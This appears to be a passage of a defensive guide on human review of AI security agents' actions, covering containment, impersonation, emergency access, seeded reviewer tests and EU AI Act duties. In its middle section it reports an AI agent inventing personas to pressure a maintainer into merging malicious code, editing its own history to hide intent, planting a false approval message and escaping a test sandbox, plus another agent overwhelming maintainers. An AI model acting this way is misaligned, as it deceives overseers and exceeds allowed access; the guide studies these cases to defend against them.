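Under this rule, the software takes the smallest reversible step that slows the intruder and tells the reviewers. It undoes the step after a fixed time unless a person confirms it. On the finance director's laptop, it would cut every connection except the one analysts use to examine the machine and reconnect it. It would leave the director's account and all other machines alone. These temporary isolations should count towards the company's cap on automatic actions. Otherwise, an attacker could use unanswered requests to get around the cap.

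The case for acting before anyone answers depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the machine really is under an intruder's control, *L* the extra loss if it stays connected while the request waits, and *C* the cost of isolating it wrongly. Isolation is the better default when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

If wrongly isolating the laptop costs £200 in lost work and leaving an intruder connected costs £20,000, isolation is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion is above about 1%. The threshold can be much higher for an online shop. M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that each week without online sales cost about £10 million in profit, which is roughly £60,000 an hour. Isolating a shop that size for four hours would cost about £240,000. If leaving the intruder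 connected would cost £1 million, isolation would be worthwhile only if the chance of a real intrusion exceeded about 19%. The company should probably pay someone to be on call for decisions like that.

Containment can also be much harder to undo than it looks. M&S shut down systems itself as a defence, which Norman called the right thing to do. He said restoring them safely was very difficult, and in July he expected work on some background systems to continue into October or November. A shutdown on that scale needs a person's decision, even though each system can be switched back on.

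The expiry time needs as much care as the timeout. If the software isolates the laptop at 11 p.m. for four hours, and nobody starts work until 7 a.m., it will reconnect an infected machine at 3 a.m., and the attacker will have succeeded by waiting. The isolation should last until well into the next staffed shift, and the software should alert a more senior person before the isolation expires.

Leaving the laptop isolated indefinitely would avoid this problem, but an unread request would then have the same effect as an approved one. The expiry forces someone to notice mistakes. For the same reason, the agent must not be able to renew an isolation by repeating its request. Confirming an isolation should require the same evidence as approving it in the first place, because a reviewer who finds the laptop already offline may be tempted to leave it offline.

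An attacker may try to use the provisional containment rule against the defenders, so the company should exempt the response team's machines and the approval system from it and have someone on call for both.

### Deadlines and requests from senior people

The company has to decide whether a claim of urgency can shorten a review. Some deadlines are real, and a shorter review can keep work from being delayed. Colleagues will also soon work around reviewers who never make allowances, but anyone can claim to be in a hurry, including an attacker.

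An urgent request should therefore move up the queue, but the reviewer should still check the same things. If there isn't time for a full check, the reviewer can approve a more limited version. For example, a supplier who needs access through the firewall by five o'clock might get it for one address and one hour. The reviewer can consider the permanent change the next day.

A deadline is suspicious if it appears only in the agent's explanation or in a private message outside the request. Agents may respond to deadlines too, as the assistant in Biometric Update's test did.

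When a senior manager asks for a quick approval, the company has to decide whether rank carries any authority at the approval step. The manager often knows more than an analyst about what an outage would cost, and someone has to accept that risk for the business. But the manager may not have seen the evidence, an impostor can pose as the manager, and a junior reviewer will find it hard to refuse either of them.

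Reviewers can use information from a manager's message, but they should not treat the message as an approval. Managers who need to approve actions should be on the list of reviewers, use their own keys and see the same screen as the other reviewers. The head of the company should also state in writing that no reviewer will be punished for taking time to verify a request, including one made in the head's own name. Otherwise, reviewers have to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of displeasing their boss.

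The signs of abuse are a request for secrecy, an instruction to avoid the reviewer on duty, and anger from a senior person when someone suggests calling them back. None of these proves an attack, since real executives do all three.

### Judging the code instead of the endorsements

Pressure can also come from people who seem to have already checked the request. In July 2026, an AI agent put this kind of pressure on the maintainer of an open-source project. A maintainer decides which proposed changes to accept, much as a reviewer decides which of an agent's requests to approve.

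*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of seven AI models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions.

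In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

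AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly believed that infecting the project would help it reach a target inside the test.

The maintainer had outside help. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters report, identifies the person who first raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Demir warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent replied that it was harmless, and a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir told Reuters that these replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone."

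He settled the question by examining the code again. SC Media reports that he ran it in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed his original conclusion. The maintainer closed the request and agreed that the code was malicious.

The same agent controlled both accounts that defended the change. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the first account thanks the second for its "independent verification". A maintainer who counted supporters would have found two accounts for the malicious code and one against it. Running the code produced a result that did not depend on how many people vouched for it.

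A SOC reviewer can apply the same approach to a server wipe. If three colleagues write that they have checked the server and the wipe should go ahead, the reviewer should still open the evidence of infection and read the command. The messages may contain useful facts, such as the time of the last backup, but the reviewer can confirm those in the backup system. Only approvals from registered reviewers should count towards the number the company requires.

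The incident also supports some of the technical safeguards around an approval. The agent changed the malicious code after Demir's warning, so anyone discussing "the change" had to know which version they meant. It also left a false message for other AI agents saying a change had been approved, which is why an executor should trust only the approval record. Examining a suspicious object is also risky. According to AISI's diagram, when a user who suspected the code tested it in an isolated environment, the agent briefly gained access to that environment. On an ordinary computer, the same test could have given it access to the user's files.

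In another case, persistence worked. The LWN article *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that in May 2026 a developer of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, discovered an apparently uncontrolled agent that had been reassigning bug reports and submitting changes. A message on a Fedora mailing list complained that the agent had submitted incorrect fixes and answered objections with generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The team behind Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora, later reversed that change, but It's FOSS reports that two related ones had already gone out in a release.

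The Fedora agent apparently did not need to invent supporters. It could produce another plausible reply with almost no effort, while the maintainer had to spend time on each one. A SOC should therefore limit argument over requests as well as the number of requests. If only new evidence can reopen a refused request, another explanation of the old evidence should not count as new.

These two cases cannot show how often pressure succeeds. AISI warns that it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions, and that it isn't certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Successful deceptions are also less likely to become public than failed ones. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is not publicly known whether the maintainer would have refused without Demir's warning.

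AISI does not treat the outcome as proof that human review is enough. It says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic only afterwards. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

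### Impersonation and account recovery

An attacker who can take over a reviewer's account doesn't need to persuade the reviewer to approve anything. Employees lose phones and forget passwords, so companies have help desks that restore their access. Help desk staff cannot recognise most callers by voice, and their job is to get people working again.

The attack on M&S began with impersonation. Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the intruders did more than ask for a new password. "They appeared as an individual, with their details," he said, adding that the point of entry also involved a third party. He did not name the third party or say whether the person deceived worked at a help desk. M&S estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million, before insurance and other recoveries.

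Norman's description is a good argument against security questions. Many people know or can buy an employee number, a date of birth or a manager's name, so the help desk can't confirm who is calling by asking for them.

A better check is for the help desk to hang up and call the number already in the company's directory, ignoring any number the caller offers. This stops a caller who only knows the employee's details, even one who has faked the caller ID. It takes a few minutes and sometimes annoys a real employee.

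Calling back fails if the attacker controls the employee's phone line or has recently changed the employee's number in the directory. When someone changes a number, the company should notify the employee at the old one and wait several days before relying on the new one for recovery. If the employee has lost the phone, the help desk can call the employee's manager on a known number and ask the manager to identify the employee in person or by video. Video is weaker because software can imitate faces and voices.

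Recovering a reviewer's access should require checks as strict as those at enrolment, when the reviewer and their key were first registered. If a reviewer had to show identity documents in person to register a passkey but can replace it with a phone call, the account is only as secure as the phone call. Attackers will choose the easier route, like the callers in Cisco Talos' report who got their own devices registered.

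Strict recovery would be hard to apply to everyone. M&S has about 50,000 people working on its systems. If each needed help with access once every two years, the help desk would handle 25,000 cases a year, or nearly 70 a day, and could hardly meet everyone in person. But if the worked example's company has ten reviewers across all its shifts and they need recovery equally often, it will handle only five cases a year and can require an office visit for each.

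The main drawback of account recovery is delay at a bad moment, such as when a reviewer loses a phone during an intrusion. The company can avoid most of these delays by giving each reviewer two keys at enrolment and keeping the second in a safe, because a reviewer with a spare key doesn't need recovery. When recovery is unavoidable, the software should notify the other reviewers and, for a day, prevent the recovered account from approving actions that are hard to reverse.

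Any contractor that runs the help desk has to follow the same rules, because an attacker can call whichever desk is more lenient. The clearest sign of abuse is a reviewer recovering an account, registering a new device and soon afterwards approving something serious. Several recovery requests for different reviewers in the same week also deserve investigation, even if the help desk refused them all.

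### Emergency access

*Emergency access* is a prepared way to act without the normal approval when waiting would do more damage. The company may need it when the approval software is down, when it can't reach a reviewer, or when an intruder controls the approval system.

An official route for emergency access is safer than an improvised one if it is narrow and each use is announced and reviewed afterwards. Having no official route would give attackers one less thing to steal, but people facing an emergency would probably make their own, such as an administrator password kept in a desk drawer. Nobody monitors such a password or knows how many copies exist.

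A narrow emergency route allows only what an emergency requires. In the worked example, it could let one named person isolate machines and disable accounts for an hour without a second approval. It should not let them wipe servers, change the list of reviewers or edit logs, because an attacker would want those powers most and a real emergency seldom requires them. The agent should have no access to this route.

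Stopping the agent needs fewer restrictions than acting in its place. Every analyst on duty should be able to stop an agent immediately without asking anyone. If they stop it by mistake, alerts wait for people to investigate them, which is usually much less harmful than an agent that continues to act for an attacker. When AISI discovered its agent's behaviour, it ended all the test runs, isolated the machines involved and disabled internal access to its most capable models. AISI says it had completed the first two steps within an hour of the alert. That hour was twice CrowdStrike's average breakout time, even though AISI's staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes.

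An announced route sends a message to all reviewers and the head of security the moment someone uses it. The person using it must not be able to suppress the message, which exposes a thief without hindering honest users. At least one copy should go through a channel outside the company's own network, since an intruder may control the email system.

The emergency route also has to work when other systems are down. Nick Folland, M&S's general counsel, advised other businesses to make sure they could operate on pen and paper, because they might have to take down their own systems to protect them. For a SOC, that means keeping the emergency credentials in a physical safe, along with a printed list of phone numbers. When M&S began restoring its systems, it allowed no remote access, and everyone working on them had to be inside a protected data centre. An emergency credential that works only from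 one guarded room is much less useful to a thief abroad, though staff may take longer to reach that room at night.

Someone who did not use the emergency access should review every use by the next working day. The reviewer should compare the recorded actions with the emergency that supposedly justified them, reverse any that went too far and replace the credentials. Even a use that did no damage needs review, because an attacker's first use may well be a small test. Managers will be tempted to skip the review when the outcome was good, because it takes time and the staff are exhausted.

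Someone is probably abusing emergency access if they use it when no incident is open, or shortly after a reviewer has refused the same action. Frequent use can also have an innocent cause. If honest staff need emergency access every week, the ordinary approval step is too slow, and the company should fix it before emergency access becomes routine.

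## Testing the workflow and judging whether it works

Even a SOC that sorts its requests well and shows them accurately may not know how many harmful ones its reviewers approve. It can test this by placing *seeded test requests*, which are harmless imitations of harmful requests, in the ordinary queue. The share that reviewers refuse is an estimate of their catch rate.

### Evidence from airports

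Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' real bags, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took over four years.

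Screeners' test scores predicted how well they caught real prohibited items. When auditors tried to smuggle such items through the same checkpoints, the odds of catching one were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's test score.

But screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they caught of the projected images, so the tests overstated their performance. Some projected images look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. A SOC should therefore treat its measured catch rate as an overestimate and trust it more for comparing months or screen designs.

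Testing may also improve the catch rate, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and tests make them appear more often. If so, the measured rate holds only while the tests continue.

### Evidence from phishing exercises

Companies also send their employees simulated phishing emails, with less encouraging results. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent these emails to 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw an error message.

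Employees in the training groups clicked on simulated phishing links only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees who didn't click received no training. A SOC shouldn't expect reviewers to learn much from a message telling them they just approved a test.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. If a company sent the first in March and the second in June, its employees would seem to have become much more careless. A SOC has the same problem if its tests vary in difficulty. It should keep the mix of easy and hard tests constant from month to month, or give each test to randomly chosen reviewers.

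Passing one test also reveals little about a person. About 10% of the employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end.

### Building a realistic and harmless test

The easiest way to make a realistic test is to take a genuine past request and change one fact that a careful reviewer could discover. In the worked example, the company's testers might take an old request to wipe a server and name a healthy server instead, or remove the network logs that confirmed the infection. The request should look like any other on the screen and arrive at an ordinary time. Before the test, an analyst who isn't one of the reviewers should check that the available evidence justifies a refusal, because otherwise a reviewer who approves the request has done nothing wrong.

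The tests should cover several kinds of error, including a wrong target, a summary that doesn't match the command, and evidence that comes only from the machine under suspicion. Tests with obvious errors are easier to write, but they mostly measure whether reviewers are paying attention.

The executor must never run a test, even if a reviewer approves it. Before a test enters the queue, the testers can register its digest with the executor as an action to block. The recorded action must include a unique request number, or the block would also stop a later, genuine request to wipe the same server. As a second barrier, the workflow software can store test approvals where the executor cannot read them.

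The list of tests needs protection too. Anyone able to edit it could keep an infected laptop connected by listing a real isolation request as a test, or stop the investigation of a harmful request by labeling it a test afterwards. Adding a test should require two people, and the agent should have no access to the list.

### How often to test, and how to avoid recognition

The company's two reviewers receive 28 requests a day. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, they would get less than one test a day between them, and reaching 59 tests would take about 70 working days. An average of two tests a day would shorten that to 30 working days. Tests would then make up nearly 7% of the queue and take about 38 minutes of the reviewers' time a day.

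The software should choose the test times at random, so that some days have no tests and others have several. If each reviewer got exactly one test a day, they could relax once they had seen it.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A SOC should replace its tests much faster, because its reviewers sit together and talk about unusual requests. It can show each reviewer a given test only once, retire the test after a few weeks, and compare the catch rate on new tests with the rate on tests colleagues have already seen.

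Telling reviewers about a test immediately after they decide prevents them from investigating a simulated attack, but it can also mislead them. Baggage screeners sometimes assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no test image. If a SOC reviewer refuses a request and learns that it wasn't a test, the request may be a real attack, so the software should open an investigation.

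### How many tests are enough

Suppose the true miss rate is *m*. If the tests are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 tests, this gives about 14%. Reviewers who catch all 20 could therefore still be missing one harmful request in seven. A similar calculation gives the limits when reviewers miss a test:

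| Tests | Missed | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 59 | 0 | Just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |

A company shouldn't require 59 catches in a row to pass, because even excellent reviewers who catch 98% of harmful requests have only a 30% chance of doing that. After a miss, the company should keep testing and recalculate the limit. If it started again from zero until a perfect run appeared, almost any team would eventually pass.

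The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the harmful requests the company worries about. Fifty-nine versions of the same wrong-server test would show little more than that reviewers check the server's name.

Comparing individual reviewers takes many more tests. Statisticians use *reliability* for the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, with the rest due to chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

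*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For example, if 50 tests give a reliability of 0.5, then 200 tests give 0.8. Buser and colleagues found that this formula closely matched their data. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 tests per screener. When a score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 tests, and ideally over 0.9, which took 481. The number of tests needed increased as scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart. In the last six months, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 tests, more than any screener had seen.

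At one test per working day, a SOC reviewer would need over ten months to reach 214 tests and about two years to reach 481. These numbers come from airport screening and may differ in a SOC, but a ranking of reviewers after a month of tests mostly reflects luck.

### Splitting the results by workload and time

An average catch rate can hide the hours when an attack is more likely to succeed. Suppose the company runs 100 tests and reviewers catch 90. During the first part of the shift they catch 72 of 75, or 96%, but towards the end they catch only 18 of 25, or 72%. An attacker who can choose the time will face a 72% catch rate rather than the 90% average.

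A drop like this is plausible. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

For each test, the company should record the time of day and how many requests the reviewer had already handled. Otherwise, it can't tell whether reviewers do badly at 4 p.m. because it is late or because they have already reviewed 20 requests. Random timing also helps, since testers who wait for a quiet moment will measure only rested reviewers.

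Each split leaves fewer tests per group. The seven misses out of 25 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 12% to 49%. If the company wanted 59 tests in each of four conditions (quiet and busy, early and late), it would need 236 tests, which would take nearly six months at two a day. It could finish sooner by running more of them in busy periods, which are rarer and more dangerous.

### Treating reviewers fairly

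Reviewers should know that the company tests them, why it does so and who sees the results, but not when a test will come. The airport screeners knew about the projected images. The healthcare organisation told its employees that it ran phishing exercises and that the results would not affect their employment.

Aviation is less lenient. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. A SOC with a few dozen results per person has little justification for doing the same. It can show reviewers their own results and give managers only the team's. If most of the team misses the same test, the most likely cause is the screen or the evidence, and the company should fix that before retraining anyone.

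Penalties also encourage reviewers to refuse anything doubtful, which improves their scores but delays legitimate work. The company should therefore measure wrong refusals as well. It can have a second analyst recheck a random sample of refusals, or plant some requests that a careful reviewer should approve.

### The records an auditor needs

Tests cover only the requests that the company planted. To judge the others, an auditor needs to know five things about each request:

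- **What the reviewer saw**, including the evidence and the version of the screen.
- **What the reviewer approved**, with every argument of the action and its digest.
- **What ran**, according to both the executor and the system it changed.
- **Who decided**, with the reviewer's signature and the duty roster for that hour.
- **How long it took**, from when the request arrived to when the reviewer opened it and decided.

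Records of how the review is set up also matter. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends providing evidence of the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention, where the reviewer escalates problems, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

As with the recorder of tool calls, the agent must not be able to alter these records, because a hijacked or misbehaving agent could hide what it did. The agent shouldn't be able to read the audit log either, since it could learn which requests were tests.

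The log should accept new entries but no changes. To make tampering visible, the software can include the previous entry's digest when it computes the next one:

digestₙ = SHA-256(digestₙ₋₁ followed by entryₙ)

Changing an old entry then changes every later digest. If the company regularly copies the latest digest to a system that the log's administrators don't control, an auditor can detect the change. The method can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, so the executor and the servers should keep separate logs for comparison.

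### Patterns that deserve investigation

| Pattern in the records | What it suggests | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions get faster during a shift, and reviewers open less of the evidence | Fatigue | The later requests were simpler |
| Requests rise sharply, and most trace back to one detection rule | Flooding | Malware is spreading |
| Serious requests wait longer while minor ones pile up | Flooding | A reviewer is off sick |
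| A server was wiped, and no approval matches | Bypass | Someone used emergency access |
| One approval matches two actions | Bypass | The executor logged a retry twice |
| A reviewer approved something while off duty | A stolen account | A colleague asked for help |

Software can check every hard-to-reverse change, instead of a sample, for signs that it bypassed approval. The worked example has 20 such changes a day, or 400 in 20 working days. Each should match exactly one valid approval, or two where the company's rules require them. The check should start from the servers' logs, because an action that went around the executor won't appear in the executor's log. The company should treat every unmatched action as an incident until someone explains it.

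Fatigue is harder to identify. A reviewer who approves a server wipe in 20 seconds probably hasn't read the evidence, but taking 20 minutes doesn't show that they read it, since they may have been away from their desk. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can satisfy it by leaving the page open. Decision times are more useful for deciding when in a shift to run extra tests.

### What an authorised exercise should cover

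Seeded tests mostly examine the reviewer's decision. In an authorised exercise, people with written permission from the company's management attack the whole workflow. They check whether each property holds:

| Part of the workflow | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The screen identifies evidence that the suspect machine could have written |
| Queue | During a flood, automatic actions stop at their limit and serious requests still get a full review |
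| Alarm | One alarm about the flood reaches someone who can investigate it |
| Approval | The executor rejects an approval that has expired, been used already or belongs to a different action |
| Permissions | The agent has no other tool or credential that achieves the same effect |
| Timeout | An unanswered request leads to the default that the company chose |
| Account recovery | The help desk follows its checks even when the caller is senior or in a hurry |
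| Emergency access | Every reviewer receives the alert, and access ends on time |
| Records | Someone who wasn't there can reconstruct what happened |

The software and the people need different amounts of testing. If the executor accepts a used approval even once, it has a fault that an attacker can probably exploit again. The company can automate such checks and repeat them after every software update. But it can learn little about the catch rate from one reviewer's mistake, and one correct refusal doesn't show that the next caller will fail.

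The written permission should name the systems the testers may touch, the hours, and a person who can stop the exercise. Destructive actions should run only on copies of servers. If a contractor runs the help desk, it must also agree. Exercises that involve an AI agent need a tightly closed environment, because agents in tests by OpenAI and the AI Security Institute reached real outside systems.

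A flood exercise takes reviewers' time away from genuine alerts, so the company should bring in extra staff for it. The company should also count the results separately, because reviewers who suspect an exercise will be unusually attentive.

### Rotation, practice and the freedom to refuse

The EU lets airport staff screen bags for only 20 minutes without a break, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period (*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*). That limit wouldn't suit a SOC, where one careful review takes about 19 minutes. But the company's reviewers need less than five hours a day for their 15 or so requests, including tests, so they can spread them over the day and do other work in between. The split test results will show whether that helps.

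Reviewers also need practice without the agent, because Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that oversight can erode the skills it depends on. Each week, every reviewer could investigate one alert from the raw logs and write a conclusion before seeing the agent's, though one alert a week is a guess at how much practice is enough. At an hour per alert, this would take the two reviewers on duty a total of two hours a week.

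The practice alerts should include some that the agent closed as harmless. No reviewer would otherwise see them, so reviewing them also gives the company a rough idea of what the agent misses. New analysts should do much more of this practice.

Reviewers must also be free to refuse. A reviewer who has to prove that a request is harmful before refusing it will approve most of the doubtful ones. "I can't confirm this" should be a sufficient reason, and reviewers should be able to stop taking requests when they reach their daily capacity. Managers shouldn't set targets for speed or for the number of approvals. The company should track how often someone overrules a refusal and what happened afterwards, because reviewers will soon stop refusing if managers overrule most of their refusals.

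### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its rules on human oversight apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk. European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the main rule, under which the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

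- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require seeded tests. Li and colleagues' results with general warnings also suggest that staying aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself.

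A stricter rule applies to certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The organisation using one may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers only these identifications, so it doesn't require two people to approve other actions, such as wiping a server. It also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

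The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to provide competent human oversight, keep logs for at least six months and tell affected workers about any such system in their workplace.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

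Companies shouldn't count on another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards. It adds that high-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that its supplier keeps redesigning could lose that exemption.

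### Whether security tools count as high-risk

Most SOC agents probably fall outside the high-risk category. Any that fall within it would most likely do so as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply. According to a passage from the Act's introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

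The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives an example that closely resembles a SOC. An AI system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to intrusions is not high-risk, but the Commission describes it as purely for cybersecurity and independent of the technology that controls the physical grid. An agent that could shut down grid control equipment wouldn't fit that description. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission also treats controlling or supervising a system that performs a safety function as a safety function.

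The Commission's guidelines on this classification may also change. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, describe the 19 May 2026 version as a draft that isn't strictly binding but will influence regulators.

A SOC could also enter the high-risk category by using AI to evaluate its reviewers. The European Commission's *Employment* treats AI that allocates work or sets pay based on people's performance as high-risk. AI that only gives employees feedback on voluntary training is outside the category. Counting caught tests in a spreadsheet doesn't involve AI, but a SOC should get legal advice if its AI scores reviewers and influences their promotion.

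### NIST's work on agents

In the United States, NIST issued a non-binding request for information on the security of AI agents in early 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the request covered human supervision, escalation, access controls, testing and the logging of agents' actions, with comments due by 9 March 2026.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls is more immediately useful to a SOC, though NIST didn't write it specifically for agents. Its advice on dual authorization and on separating access control from auditing applies whether a person or an agent proposes the action. An auditor can check both today by looking at who can change the list of reviewers and who can edit the log.
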